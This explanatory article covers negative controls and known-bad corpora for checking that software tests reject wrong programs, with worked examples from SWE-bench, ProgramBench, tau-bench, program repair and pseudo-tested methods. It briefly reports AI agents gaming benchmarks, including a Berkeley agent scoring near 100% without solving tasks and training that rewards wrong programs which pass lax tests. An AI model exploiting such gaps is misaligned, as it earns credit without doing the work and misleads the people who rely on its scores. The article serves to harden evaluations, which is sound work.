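# Negative controls and known-bad corpora: testing whether an evaluation can reject wrong software

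## What is a negative control for a software test?

A negative control for a software test is a program that testers know is wrong and run to see whether the test rejects it. If the test passes the program, the test is defective, and its earlier passes are weaker evidence that other programs were correct. Medical and chemical laboratories routinely run similar checks on their assays. Since the 1970s, software testers have used a version called mutation testing, in which a tool makes many copies of a program, each with a small error added, and counts how many of them the tests catch.

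### The oracle problem

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines an oracle as a procedure that distinguishes a system's correct behaviours from its incorrect ones, and traces the word to a 1978 paper by William Howden. An oracle may be a file of expected answers, a numerical comparison, a proof checker, a simulation, or a person reading the screen.

The oracle for a function that squares its input is easy to write because it only has to check that input *i* gives output *i*². Most programs have no such formula, and the difficulty of telling right output from wrong without one is called the oracle problem. Barr and colleagues regard it as the bottleneck of automated testing. Researchers have spent decades on generating test inputs, with considerable success, but generating an input does not produce the expected output. Without a full specification,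 testers may require a new version of a program to behave like the previous one, or check only for behavior that is wrong in any program, such as crashing. If they can do neither, a person has to check the results.

An oracle *D* takes the record of a test run (its inputs and outputs) and returns true, false or, for some runs, nothing. Barr and colleagues compare it with a ground truth *G*, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer and that nobody has except in trivial cases. *D* is sound if everything it accepts is acceptable, *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*), and complete if it accepts everything acceptable, *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*). In general, no oracle is both sound and complete.

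These definitions apply to a single run, but an evaluation passes or fails a whole program after a handful of runs. A wrong program can therefore pass because the tests never supply an input on which it breaks, or because they supply one but check the wrong thing. The verdict is the same either way, so "oracle" here means everything that produces the verdict, including the choice of inputs. A false acceptance is a wrong program that the oracle passes, and a false rejection is a correct program that it fails.

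### Controls, from the laboratory to software

Laboratory scientists check their methods against samples whose result they already know. *From Samples to Insights into Metabolism*, a guide to measuring small molecules in biological samples, gives the usual definitions. The experimenter expects a change in a positive control, and seeing it confirms that the method works. The experimenter expects no change in a negative control, so seeing one means that an unknown variable could cause a false-positive conclusion.

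A test for eye irritants that uses cattle corneas has a typical pair of controls. According to *Laser Light-Based Opacitometer ‘Peira LLBO 180’*, technicians include pure ethanol, a known irritant, to check that the assay responds, and weak salt water to check that the assay conditions don't produce a response by themselves. US rules also require such pairs in clinical laboratories. According to a chart of those rules from the Wadsworth Center (2021), New York State's public health laboratory, each qualitative procedure needs a negative and a positive control at least once on every day that the laboratory tests patients' specimens. For growing viruses in cell culture, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) specifies uninfected cells or a cell substrate control as the negative control, incubated alongside the other cultures.

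The early COVID-19 tests show why these blanks are needed. State laboratories reported that parts of a diagnostic kit from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gave a signal with no virus present. The agency's own investigation, *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV)*, attributed one false signal to contamination and another to a design flaw that let two ingredients of the assay bind to each other. *Performance Assessment of SARS-CoV-2 PCR Assays Developed by WHO Referral Laboratories* describes two assays that came out positive for every specimen, including the negative controls. A sample from an infected patient would have correctly tested positive on both, so only the samples without virus revealed the fault.

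In a software test, the submitted program corresponds to the sample and a "pass" corresponds to the signal. The oracle is supposed to detect working software. A positive control is a correct program, which the oracle must accept, and a negative control is a wrong one, which it must reject. A known-bad corpus is a collection of wrong programs kept for use as negative controls. Its simplest member is the null submission, a program that does nothing, much like the dish of uninfected cells.

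A negative control is a wrong program used to test the oracle. Negative *testing* instead uses invalid input to test the program. A tester might supply a number where the program expects a list, then check that the program refuses it properly. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of tests written with large language models, mentions exLong, a tool that specialises in tests for exceptions, the errors a program raises when something goes wrong. A suite could consist entirely of such tests and still never have been run on a wrong program.

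### Why a passing reference solution is not enough

Evaluation developers commonly write a reference solution, an implementation they believe is correct, and run it through their own tests. If it fails, something needs fixing. Passing shows that the oracle can accept a program, but not that it can reject one, because an oracle that accepts everything would also pass the reference solution and every other positive control.

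The simplest test that can never fail is the single line `Assert(True)`. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025) use it as their example of a test without value in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*. Few people would write it on purpose, but they point out that a test can execute many lines of a program and then end in an assertion that can never fail either. Such a test raises coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, but can never reveal a bug.

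Their running example is a database record for a product, which should start with an empty list of supplier locations. The test fetches the list, `locs`, and asserts `not locs`. In Python, that expression is true for both an empty list and `None`, which represents the absence of a value, so the test still passes if a bug leaves the field as `None`. The repaired assertion checks that `locs` is not `None` and that its length is zero. Both assertions pass on a correct program, however often anyone runs them, so telling them apart requires a wrong program, such as the one that leaves the field as `None`.

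Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, describes the same problem in a larger piece of software. His verifier checks whether a bundle of evidence files supports the numbers declared in the bundle. An outside engineer declared 9999 verdicts where the true figure was 3, and replaced an evidence file with the four characters `null`. The verifier recomputed its totals from no data, found no mismatch, and passed the bundle. Hill calls this a vacuous pass, meaning that the verifier accepts a bundle although the intended comparison was absent or never took place. After fixing this flaw, he disabled, one at a time, the 112 statements that allowed the verifier to reject a bundle. Disabling 75 of them caused no failures in the test suite or in the checks on a corpus of tampered bundles, which he had built to prove that the verifier could reject them. This is a single-author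 preprint about the author's own system, so the proportion may not hold for other software. The method does apply elsewhere, since anyone can disable a check and see whether any tests fail.

### Two measures and a worked table

An oracle that rejects everything would do splendidly on negative controls, so a count of rejected wrong programs needs a companion. Liang and colleagues propose a pair. Let $P^-$ be a pool of faulty programs and $P^+$ a pool of correct ones. For a test suite $T$:

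$$\mathrm{DetectFault}(T)=\frac{\text{programs in } P^- \text{ that } T \text{ rejects}}{|P^-|}\qquad \mathrm{RejectLegal}(T)=\frac{\text{programs in } P^+ \text{ that } T \text{ rejects}}{|P^+|}$$

A good suite has a DetectFault near 1 and a RejectLegal near 0. One minus DetectFault is the false acceptance rate on the pool, and RejectLegal is the false rejection rate. Liang and colleagues recommend these two measures but did not calculate them for any of the studies they surveyed. Their survey is a preprint, and they say that no one has independently validated its classification of the literature, but the definitions do not depend on that classification.

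Their own illustration is a sorting function, and it makes a convenient worked example. Suppose the requirement is to return the records of a list in order of their keys, without altering the original list. Nothing in it fixes the order of two records with equal keys. Five programs meet the requirement: each copies the list first, and each uses a different sorting algorithm. Eight do not:

1. returns the list unsorted
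2. returns an empty list
3. sorts in descending order
4. drops records whose keys repeat
5. leaves the last record out of place
6. returns the smallest record over and over
7. returns one fixed list, typed in beforehand
8. sorts correctly, but in the caller's own list

Of three possible suites, Suite A runs the program and then asserts `True`. Suite B is missing a library, so it fails before it runs the program. Suite C runs the program on several varied lists and compares each result, record by record, with the stored output of a reference solution.

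| Suite | Wrong programs rejected | DetectFault | Correct programs rejected | RejectLegal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: accepts all | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| B: rejects all | 8 of 8 | 1 | 5 of 5 | 1 |
| C: discriminates | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 of 5 | 0.20 |

Suite C lets program 8 through because it looks only at the returned list, which is right. To catch the fault it would have to keep a copy of the original list and compare that too. It also rejects one correct program, whose algorithm happens to put two equal-keyed records the other way round from the reference solution. That program broke no rule. (What false rejections cost, and whether stricter tests bring more of them, is a subject of its own.)

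In Barr and colleagues' terms, suite A is complete and suite B is sound, but neither is useful. Running the reference solution immediately reveals the fault in B but not the one in A. Merging the two fractions into one percentage of correct verdicts is also unwise. Suite A would score 5 out of 13 and suite B 8 out of 13, but only because the pool holds more wrong programs than right ones. With 8 right programs and 5 wrong ones, A would score higher.

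Both fractions depend on the pools being non-empty, the programs running, and the labels being trustworthy. The correct label for a program depends on the requirement. If records with equal keys had been required to keep their original order, the program that suite C rejected would belong in $P^-$, and C would have been right to reject it.

"False positive" has two opposite meanings in this literature. Harman and colleagues use it for a test that fails when it should pass, while Liang and colleagues note that the repository of one benchmark, TOGBench, uses it for wrong programs that still pass. Calling the first "false rejection" and the second "false acceptance" is clumsier but unambiguous.

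### Mutants

Writing wrong programs by hand is slow, so mutation testing generates them automatically. *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) introduced the method to practising programmers. A mutant is a copy of a program with one small deliberate change. Take a function that returns the larger of two whole numbers, by the rule "if *a* > *b*, return *a*; otherwise return *b*". Changing > to < gives a mutant that returns the smaller number. This mutant survives a test that tries only 3 and 3, because it still returns 3. A test that tries 3 and 5 rejects it, which testers call killing the mutant. Changing > to ≥ instead gives an equivalent mutant, which always returns the same number as the original, so no test should reject it. Since a mutant may survive because the test is weak or because the change is harmless, a surviving mutant counts as a negative control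 only after somebody has shown that it misbehaves.

Program mutation relies on two assumptions to justify using small changes, which look like a poor model of real mistakes. The first is what DeMillo and colleagues called the coupling effect, that in many cases tests that uncover simple errors also uncover much more complex ones. The second is what Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) call the competent programmer hypothesis in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*. It holds that a competent programmer's program is either correct or close to a correct one, so the nearby alternatives are the ones worth ruling out. Both assumptions are about how people write programs, and they could fail for programs produced in other ways.

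### Test verdicts as scores and rewards

Harman and colleagues observe that working engineers have had to care more about false alarms than about missed bugs. False alarms waste people's time, and enough of them will lead a company to abandon a testing tool. Missed bugs are less likely to have that effect, and nobody can count them directly without perfect knowledge of what the software should do. Seeding a program with mutants gives only an estimate of their number.

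Accepting some wrong programs is a bigger problem when test results become a score. Researchers rank AI models by how many of their programs pass tests on programming tasks. Suppose two models each write 100 programs. The first writes 50 correct programs, plus 2 wrong ones that the tests accept. The second writes 45 correct programs, plus 12 wrong ones that the tests accept. The published scores are 52 and 57, so the weaker model ranks first. A lax test preserves the ranking if it inflates every model's score equally, and Liang and colleagues note that tests can improve the choice among candidate programs even when some of the tests are incorrect. But finding out how lax a test is, and which kinds of wrong program it accepts, requires negative controls.

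Test verdicts also serve as rewards in training. Liang and colleagues describe CURE, a method that trains a program generator and a test generator together. In its main setting, unit tests taken as ground truth label the generated programs as correct or wrong, and these labels are used to compute the rewards for both generators. If the unit tests accept a wrong program, it gets the same reward as a correct one, and training makes similar programs more likely.

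## What happens when the submission does nothing?

A null submission takes almost no effort to make. For a bug-fixing task, it is the repository with the bug still in it. For a command-line program, it is an executable that starts and exits. For a task that an AI agent carries out step by step, it is an agent that ends the session immediately. If the task requires some action, the null submission is clearly wrong. Its score is the baseline for doing no work, and other scores are meaningful only if they are higher.

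### The fail-to-pass rule

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, gives a language model a software project and a bug report from GitHub, and asks for a patch, a set of edits that fixes the bug. The tasks come from real projects where a developer had already fixed the bug and added tests along with the fix. SWE-bench ran those tests on the project without the fix and then with it, and kept only tasks with at least one fail-to-pass test, which is a test that fails without the fix and passes with it.

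Those two runs are a negative and a positive control. The unpatched repository is the null submission, and the developer's patch is the reference solution. A fail-to-pass test has to fail on the first and pass on the second. A test that fails on both may be broken, like suite B in the sorting example.

Tests that pass both times, called pass-to-pass tests, cannot detect the bug, but they can catch patches that break something else. OpenAI describes the same two requirements in SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark, where a solution has to pass new tests for a feature without breaking what already worked. The null submission passes every pass-to-pass test. Suppose a task has 2 fail-to-pass tests and 98 pass-to-pass tests. The untouched repository passes 98% of them, so rewarding a model for its share of passing tests would give it 98% of the reward for doing nothing. SWE-bench counts a task as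 resolved only if both groups pass in full, so the untouched repository scores zero on every task.

### ProgramBench's dummy program

The fail-to-pass rule needs a "before" version to run the tests on. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Meta, had to use a substitute because its tasks start with no code. Each task gives a model a compiled program, which it can run but not read, and the program's documentation. The model has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg.

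An AI agent wrote about four-fifths of the tests by running the original program on many inputs and recording what it did. It took the rest from the projects' own test suites, for a total of 248,853 tests and a median of 770 per task. Some of these tests check very little. One ran a program with `--help` and asserted only that the exit code was zero, the conventional signal of success, so a program that printed nothing and exited normally would pass. Another read the program's output inside a block of code that ignored every error, including the failure of the test's own assertion, so hardly any program could fail it.

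Yang and colleagues used two filters against such tests. The first is a linter, which inspects code without running it. It has 21 rules for weak tests, and the agent had to revise whatever the linter flagged. The second filter runs each test, which must pass reliably on the original program and fail on a dummy binary that they describe as a trivially incorrect implementation. On average, the dummy passed 18.5% of a task's tests without the quality checks and 3.7% with them. Yang and colleagues then deleted the tests that the dummy still passed, which affected 24 tasks.

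Free points on that scale could make up a good part of a weak model's score, since the two weakest of the nine models averaged 15.9% and 16.9% on the final tests. Yang and colleagues also ran four stronger models on tests written with and without the checks. Pass rates were 20 to 30 percentage points lower with the checks, but the models ranked in the same order.

The linter and the dummy catch different faults. The linter flagged one test that looked for a single asterisk in the output. A dummy that prints nothing fails that test, so the dummy filter would have kept it, even though a program that answered every command with an asterisk would pass. The choice of dummy also matters, but running two takes only seconds. If a test checks only that a misspelt option leads to a non-zero exit code, a dummy that always exits with 0 will fail it and a dummy that always exits with 1 will pass.

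### Tests that the reference fails

The other half of ProgramBench's filter has drawn criticism. A commenter under *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, an online post about the benchmark, looked through several of the published test suites and found that each contained tests ignored with the reason "gold_fail", which apparently means that the original program had failed them. One task had 79 such tests, about 10% of its total. The commenter, who disclaims any professional experience in software, took this as a sign that something was wrong with how the tests were made.

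A positive control is meant to discard such tests. Yang and colleagues say they run each test on the original program several times and drop any that does not pass consistently. A dropped test cannot lower a model's score. Still, losing 10% of a suite suggests that the agent writing the tests often recorded an expectation that the program did not meet when it ran again, either because the agent made a mistake or because the output varies. Some unstable tests may have passed every run by luck and stayed in. If the dropped tests were mostly for one feature, the suite would also test that feature poorly. We can't tell from one suite's count whether either happened.

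The post itself makes a different complaint, that the tests for seqtk, a tool for biological sequences, use two subcommands missing from the documentation given to the model. Yang and colleagues report that they audited all 200 tasks and found no such test. The two controls cannot settle this disagreement, because a test of an undocumented feature still meets the filter's requirement that the original program pass and the dummy fail.

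When the benchmark came out, none of the nine models had passed every test of any task, so the original programs were the only ones known to pass a whole suite. But according to Snorkel AI, GPT-5.5 later completed a first task, the terminal program cmatrix.

A company called Vetto has released *ProgramBench Vetted*, its own set of 50 tasks on the same plan. It keeps the basic filter, which requires that the original program pass each test and a dummy fail it. Most of its changes are to the steps around that filter. Five models make up to 15 separate attempts at writing the tests, and a deduplication step then removes overlapping tests, because a program could otherwise earn credit many times for one behaviour. AI "judges" inspect each task, AI "doctors" repair it, other agents try to cheat it, and human reviewers make the final decision.

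Vetto also wants to prevent a program from earning most of a task's score with a shallow interface. Such a program might print the right help text and do little else, which is only slightly more than the dummy does. Vetto is describing its own product, so its claim that the tasks are fairer and more reliable would need independent confirmation.

### An agent that ends the session

The same two controls work when the submission is a series of actions. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks at the command line, uses an "oracle" agent, which carries out the reference solution, and a no-op agent, which does nothing, to validate its tasks. (This use of "oracle" is the opposite of the one here, where the oracle is whatever judges the result.)

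The tau-bench benchmark shows what can happen without the second agent. It simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. The agent talks to a customer and can change records in a database. The grader then compares the final database with the expected one and, for some tasks, checks the agent's replies for required text. Some customers ask for things the agent ought to refuse, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged.

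Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested tau-bench with an agent that returned immediately. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time, passed 35% of the airline tasks. Researchers also measure reliability by how often an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. An ordinary agent's score on this measure tends to fall as *k* grows, but the do-nothing agent's score stays at 38%, so it looks better by comparison. These figures describe tau-bench as it stood in 2025, not necessarily as it is now.

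Zhu and colleagues found a similar gap in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. Its judge, a language model, marked an empty reply correct for tasks labelled "N/A".

Zhu and colleagues also drew up a checklist for benchmark developers, and two of its items correspond to the two controls. The first is to provide an automatic solver that completes every task, and the second is to report the results of trivial agents. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, six met the first item and only one met the second. That one was GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, which was credited for reporting the results of a search engine, although a search engine does more than an idle agent. Tau-bench met the first item, but its reference solutions did not show how well an idle agent would do.

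### Checking that something did not happen

The refused refund is an awkward requirement because it is met when something doesn't happen. Many safety requirements take this form. For example, the program must not send the secret file or delete the customer's record. A program that does nothing meets all of them. A developer who insisted that every test fail on a null submission would have to discard the tests for these requirements, including some of the most important ones.

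Sometimes the fix is to add a positive assertion to the same test. One ProgramBench test for the database DuckDB loads two people, Alice with the value 100 and Bob with 200, and asks for the names with a value above 150. The test requires that Bob appear in the output and that Alice not appear. A program that prints nothing passes the check on Alice but fails the check on Bob. ProgramBench's linter flags tests that contain only negative assertions.

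That works when a single command should produce one thing and withhold another. If the right response is a refusal, the test needs a second run in which the software must do something. *Doc2Harness*, a preprint by Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026), presents a benchmark with many such pairs of runs. Models are asked to write a harness, the software that connects a language model to the outside world by sending it requests, running its tools and enforcing its permissions. The tests run each harness with a mock model, a script that issues fixed commands where a real model would choose its own.

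Their main example concerns a symlink, a small file that redirects to another file. The harness's file tools must not read anything outside its workspace. In the test, a symlink in the workspace points to an outside file, and the script makes the harness open the link with its read tool. The test passes if the outside file's content never appears in the harness's requests to the model. A harness that detects and blocks the forbidden read passes, but so does one whose read tool cannot read any file. Ge and colleagues, like Hill, call the second case a vacuous pass.

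They rule it out with what they call positive controls. In the sense used so far, a positive control is a correct program. Theirs is a further check on the same program, whose correctness is still unknown, using a request that ought to succeed. The symlink test has two:

- The script opens the same link through the shell, to which the restriction does not apply. The outside file must be readable. If it isn't, the link may never have worked, and the failure of the read tool is no evidence of a block.
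- The script swaps in a symlink to a file inside the workspace and opens it with the read tool. This time the content must appear in the requests to the model.

Applied to five possible harnesses, the checks come out as follows.

| Harness | Outside content stays out of the requests | Shell can open the outside link | Read tool can open an inside link | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks only reads that leave the workspace | yes | yes | yes | pass |
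| Does nothing at all | yes | no | no | fail |
| Has a dead read tool but a working shell | yes | yes | no | fail |
| Refuses every symlink | yes | yes | no | fail |
| Follows every symlink | no | yes | yes | fail |

If the first check were the only one, four of the five would pass, and three of those four are wrong. The harness that refuses every symlink keeps the secret, but it fails because links inside the workspace are legitimate and users need them.

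Other tests in the benchmark use a third control, which reads an ordinary file and confirms that its content reaches the requests. The symlink test doesn't need it because the check on the inside link already confirms that file content gets through. Adding the control would distinguish a broken read tool from a refusal to follow any symlink, but submissions with either fault already fail the test.

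Of the 328 test cases, 130 have at least one such control (114 have one, 15 have two and one has three). If a control fails, its test case counts as failed, whatever the test case's own result. A separate, earlier check rejects any harness that still contains placeholder code, so the controls are most useful against a harness that mostly works but does nothing in one place.

The controls depend on a clear specification. A harness that also confined shell commands to the workspace would leak nothing, yet it would fail the shell control. Ge and colleagues can defend that verdict only because their specification exempts shell commands from the restriction.

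Pairing would also have helped tau-bench. Each customer with a non-refundable ticket could be paired with one who has a refundable ticket and makes the same request. The agent would get credit only for handling both correctly, so the do-nothing agent would fail every such pair.

### What a null submission cannot reveal

An oracle that rejects the null submission may still accept a program that does very little. Zhu and colleagues tried a second bad agent on tau-bench, which replied with all the data it had. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the shop tasks, slightly more than the idle agent, because in a few tasks the reply happened to contain the text that the grader checked for. Repairing every task that the idle agent passed would not fix those few.

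*How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that an agent built at the University of California, Berkeley, scored at or near 100% on six of eight agent benchmarks without solving a single task. In more ordinary cases, a test of GPU code can accept a routine that outputs only zeros, and a patch can satisfy every fail-to-pass test without fixing the bug.

The sorting example shows how little a suite has to check to pass this control. Suppose a suite runs the function on varied lists, some with repeated keys, and checks only that the returned list has the right length. It rejects a function that returns nothing, but it accepts five of the eight wrong programs listed earlier: one leaves the list unsorted, one sorts it in descending order, one misplaces the last record, one repeats the smallest record, and one sorts the caller's own list.

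## Do the tests fail when the core logic is deleted?

A working program with one part removed is harder to reject than a program that does nothing, because it still starts, reads its input and gets most things right. If the missing part mattered, at least one test should fail, but often none does. Some of the clearest evidence comes from automated program repair, where many of the edits that made a failing test pass were deletions.

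### Repairs that removed the feature

GenProg, RSRepair and AE are systems that try to repair bugs in C programs automatically. Each generates many edited versions of a faulty program and accepts any that passes the tests, including at least one that the original fails. According to the publications on these systems, GenProg fixed 55 of 105 defects in large programs, AE fixed 54 of the same 105, and RSRepair fixed all 24 that its developers tried.

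Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, downloaded the patches and reran the tests. They call a patch plausible if the patched program gives the right output on every test input. Of GenProg's 414 patches, 304 were not plausible, and GenProg had accepted them because its test scripts checked too little. For libtiff, a library for image files, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program exited with code 0, so a tool that wrote no image could have passed. For the PHP interpreter, the test harness used the patched interpreter to run the test script and then checked only part of the exit status, so a patch could pass by crashing the interpreter.

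Qi and colleagues examined the remaining 110 plausible GenProg patches one by one and found that 5 were correct. Of the 110, 104 had the same effect as a single deletion, either removing one statement or block or inserting a `return` or `exit` that skips the code after it. Of RSRepair's 44 plausible patches, 4 were correct and 37 amounted to deletions. Of AE's 27, 3 were correct and 22 amounted to deletions. For each wrong patch, a test case exposed the fault.

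A patch that deletes a safety check can pass every test if no test supplies an input the check should reject. Suppose the check wrongly rejects a valid file, and one test fails because of it. Deleting the check makes that test pass and doesn't affect the others. This happened in libtiff, where the patches removed a faulty check for integer overflow and so brought back an old vulnerability that let a remote attacker run code. Other patches broke ordinary uses of a program, such as decompressing files.

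Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a repair system that can only remove functionality. It forces the condition of an `if` statement to be always true or always false, inserts a `return`, or deletes a statement. It tries these edits on up to 500 statements that seem related to the bug and accepts any edit that makes the program pass the tests. They ran it on the 105 defects, using the repaired test scripts.

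| System | Defects tried | Reported as fixed | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

Kali is a baseline for program repair, as the do-nothing agent was for tau-bench. It shows how many defects a system can appear to fix without writing any new logic. GenProg, RSRepair and AE did no better than Kali, so their plausible patches were not evidence that they could do more than delete functionality.

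Kali also fixed three defects correctly, because sometimes the correct fix is to remove code. So a deletion, like any other mutant, is not automatically a negative control.

Qi and colleagues also corrected GenProg's test scripts, added tests that exposed its wrong patches, and ran it again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong, for two defects. After they added tests for those patches, it produced none. The stronger tests stopped GenProg from getting credit for wrong repairs, as an evaluation's tests should, but did not make it better at repairing programs.

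### Emptying one method at a time

Kali searched for deletions that would make a failing test pass, whereas extreme mutation starts with a program whose tests all pass and searches for deletions that leave them passing. *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner, 2016) applied extreme mutation to open-source Java projects to find out whether coverage is a good guide to what tests can catch.

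Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, repeated the work with a new tool and more projects. Their procedure treats each method, the Java term for a function that belongs to a class, as follows:

1. Check that the tests run the method. Skip methods that few people would test on their own, such as those that only read or set one field.
2. Replace the body. If the method returns nothing, leave it empty. Otherwise make one variant for each of a few fixed return values: `true` and `false` for a yes-or-no answer, 0 and 1 for a whole number, `""` and `"A"` for text, and `null` for most objects.
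3. Run the tests on each variant separately, with the rest of the program intact.
4. If no test fails on any variant, call the method pseudo-tested. A single failure on a single variant is enough to clear it.

One of their examples is a list class that also counts its own changes. Its `add` method stores an item and then calls `incrementVersion`, which adds one to the count. The only test adds an item and asserts that the list has size 1. The test runs `incrementVersion`, so a coverage report shows it as covered, but the test still passes when the method's body is removed.

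The rule in step 4 is lenient. Suppose a method decides whether a user may log in, and its tests try only valid users. The variant that always returns `false` fails those tests, so the method is not pseudo-tested, even though the variant that always returns `true` passes them and would let everybody in. *Descartes* (2018), a paper on the tool that Vera-Pérez and colleagues used, acknowledges that the results are coarse-grained.

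Even so, Vera-Pérez and colleagues found pseudo-tested methods in all 21 of their projects. Of the 28,808 methods they analysed, 2,540 (9%) were pseudo-tested, and the share in a single project ranged from 1% to 46%. The two projects with the most thorough tests, which covered 97% and 98% of their lines, had two such methods each. By contrast, SCIFIO, a library for scientific images, had 72. Of these, 62 wrote metadata into medical images, and no test checked that metadata.

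By their account, the rates in the 2016 study were higher, from 6% to 53%. They attribute the difference to leaving out deprecated methods and adding two kinds of variant. Niedermayr and colleagues judged the ratio acceptable for unit tests, which exercise a small piece of code, but not for system tests, which run large portions of a program. That fits the list example, because a test that runs a lot of code tends to run much that its assertions don't check.

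Ordinary mutation testing can miss these gaps. Vera-Pérez and colleagues describe `load`, a method in jsoup, a library for web pages. A standard tool made 69 small changes inside it, and the tests caught them all, a mutation score of 100%, because each change crashed the program. But with the whole body removed, nothing crashed and all the tests passed. This case was extreme, and on average tests caught far fewer small changes in pseudo-tested methods than in other methods.

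Not every pseudo-tested method needs fixing. Vera-Pérez and colleagues reviewed 101 of them with the developers of three projects, who thought only 30 were worth more testing. A check on the wording of an error message, for example, may not be worth writing. The 9% therefore shows how many places there are to look at, not how much important logic goes unchecked.

Descartes, an extension of the Java mutation tool PITest, automates the whole procedure. For Rust, cargo-mutants likewise replaces function bodies with simple return values. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021), an industrial case study, recommends highlighting pseudo-tested code in coverage reports and running the analysis while developers are still writing the tests.

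Deletion can also target single statements. In Hill's experiment with the verifier of evidence bundles, the tests and tampered bundles caught 37 of 112 such deletions. Fixing the four flaws he had found by hand, and adding a test for each, brought the count to only 39 of 119, while testing the individual rejections brought it to 112 of 119. The larger gain was partly to be expected, since he aimed the new tests at the deletions that had survived. But the small gain from the first four tests shows that a test for one past bug may do little to protect the checks around it.

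### Why the tests stay green

Vera-Pérez and colleagues picked out eight faults in the tests of seven projects and reported them to the developers, who merged every pull request. Several of the faults can be shown in just a few lines.

In Apache Commons Codec, a library for encoding text, a test goes through pairs of names and asks whether the two encode alike. (This code and the excerpts below are simplified.)

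```java
for (String[] pair : data) {
    boolean same = encoder.isEncodeEqual(pair[1], pair[0]);
}
```

The test never checks `same`, so it passes whatever the method returns. The value should be `true` for every pair. When Vera-Pérez and colleagues added that assertion, they found that the first pair in the test data was wrong, which had gone unnoticed because nobody had checked the result.

Sometimes there is an assertion, but an empty method satisfies it. Apache Commons IO has an output stream that copies whatever it receives to two other streams:

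```java
tee.write(array);
assertByteArrayEquals(first.toByteArray(), second.toByteArray());
```

If `write` does nothing, both streams are empty, so they are equal. The repaired test writes the same data directly to a third stream and compares both copies with the third stream.

A test can also swallow an exception. In Apache Commons Collections, some lists do not allow additions, and calling `add` on their iterators must raise an exception. The test was:

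```java
try {
    it.add(value);
} catch (Exception ex) {}
```

With `add` emptied, no exception occurs, and the test reaches its end and passes. The repair is to put `fail();` on the line after the call to `add`. If `add` works, the exception skips that line. If `add` does nothing, the line runs and the test fails. (In Java, `fail()` raises an error of a kind that `catch (Exception ex)` does not catch, so the test can't swallow that as well.)

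In Amazon's SDK for Java, the assertion was sound but in the wrong place. It was inside a fake network socket, in a function that the method under test was supposed to call. Once the method's body was deleted, nothing called that function, so the assertion never ran.

### Expected values that move with the fault

An assertion can run and look at the right output, yet be unable to fail because the code under test also supplies the expected value. Consider this line from an imaginary online shop:

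```java
assertEquals(cart.total(), invoice.amount());
```

If `amount()` gets its figure by calling `total()`, any mistake in `total()` changes both sides of the test's comparison. If the body of `total()` is replaced with `return 0`, the test compares 0 with 0 and still passes.

Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, measured the cost of such tests in an air traffic control simulator. Aircraft that have to wait fly a holding pattern, an oval circuit whose width is twice the aircraft's turn radius. One test measures the width that a simulated aircraft flies and requires it to be within 6% of an expected width, which the test calculated like this:

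```typescript
expectedWidth = 2 * holdTurnRadiusNM(aircraft.trueAirspeedKt);
```

Both the radius function and the aircraft's speed come from the simulator. Suppose a mutant changes the pattern speed from 230 knots to 200. The radius here varies with the square of the speed, so the circuit shrinks to (200/230)² ≈ 0.76 of its proper width, which is 24% too narrow and far outside the permitted 6%. But the test calculates its expected width from the same wrong speed, so the expected width shrinks too.

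In general, let *m* be the measured width and *e* the expected one. The test requires

$$0.94 \le \frac{m}{e} \le 1.06.$$

If a fault multiplies both *m* and *e* by the same factor *k*, the ratio is still *km*/*ke* = *m*/*e*. No input can expose the fault, so generating more inputs doesn't help. The project's developers had been running these tests for a month, over 29 changes to the core code, and the tests passed every time.

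Canedo made 46 mutants of the module for holding patterns. The original property tests, which check general rules on generated flights, killed 12. Two later versions kept the same assertions and changed only the source of the expected value. The tests killed 13 mutants when the radius was calculated from the published formula instead of the simulator's function, and 21 when the speed also came from published limits.

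The reverse experiment started with a healthy test of a timer that smooths out a flickering signal. The test kept its own count of elapsed time and killed 18 of 19 mutants. Canedo then replaced that count with the timer's count, a change that many reviewers might welcome because it removes duplicate work, and the test killed only 14. A third version compared the timer with a separately written model of it and killed the same 18 as the original.

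These results come from a preprint by one author about one system, and the gains are smaller than they look. Eight of the nine mutants gained in the holding-pattern test lie on three lines of code and produce the same symptom, a wrong speed. The project's hand-written tests already killed eight of the nine. Canedo also tried the repair in six places where a test borrowed a value from the code under test, and two of them accounted for 11 of the 12 mutants gained. Borrowing a value weakens a test mainly when the value sets the size of the thing being compared. It may do no harm if the value only decides where a simulated aircraft starts. The cancellation, though, follows from arithmetic and does not depend on the sample.

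The work also uncovered a live bug. When two aircraft come too close, the simulator should tell one to climb and the other to descend. Canedo wrote a test for this, and it failed because the simulator told two aircraft on final approach to climb. The bug was not visible in the logs because they recorded the instructions before a later step overrode them. All 147 recorded alerts therefore showed one aircraft climbing and the other descending.

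### Checked coverage

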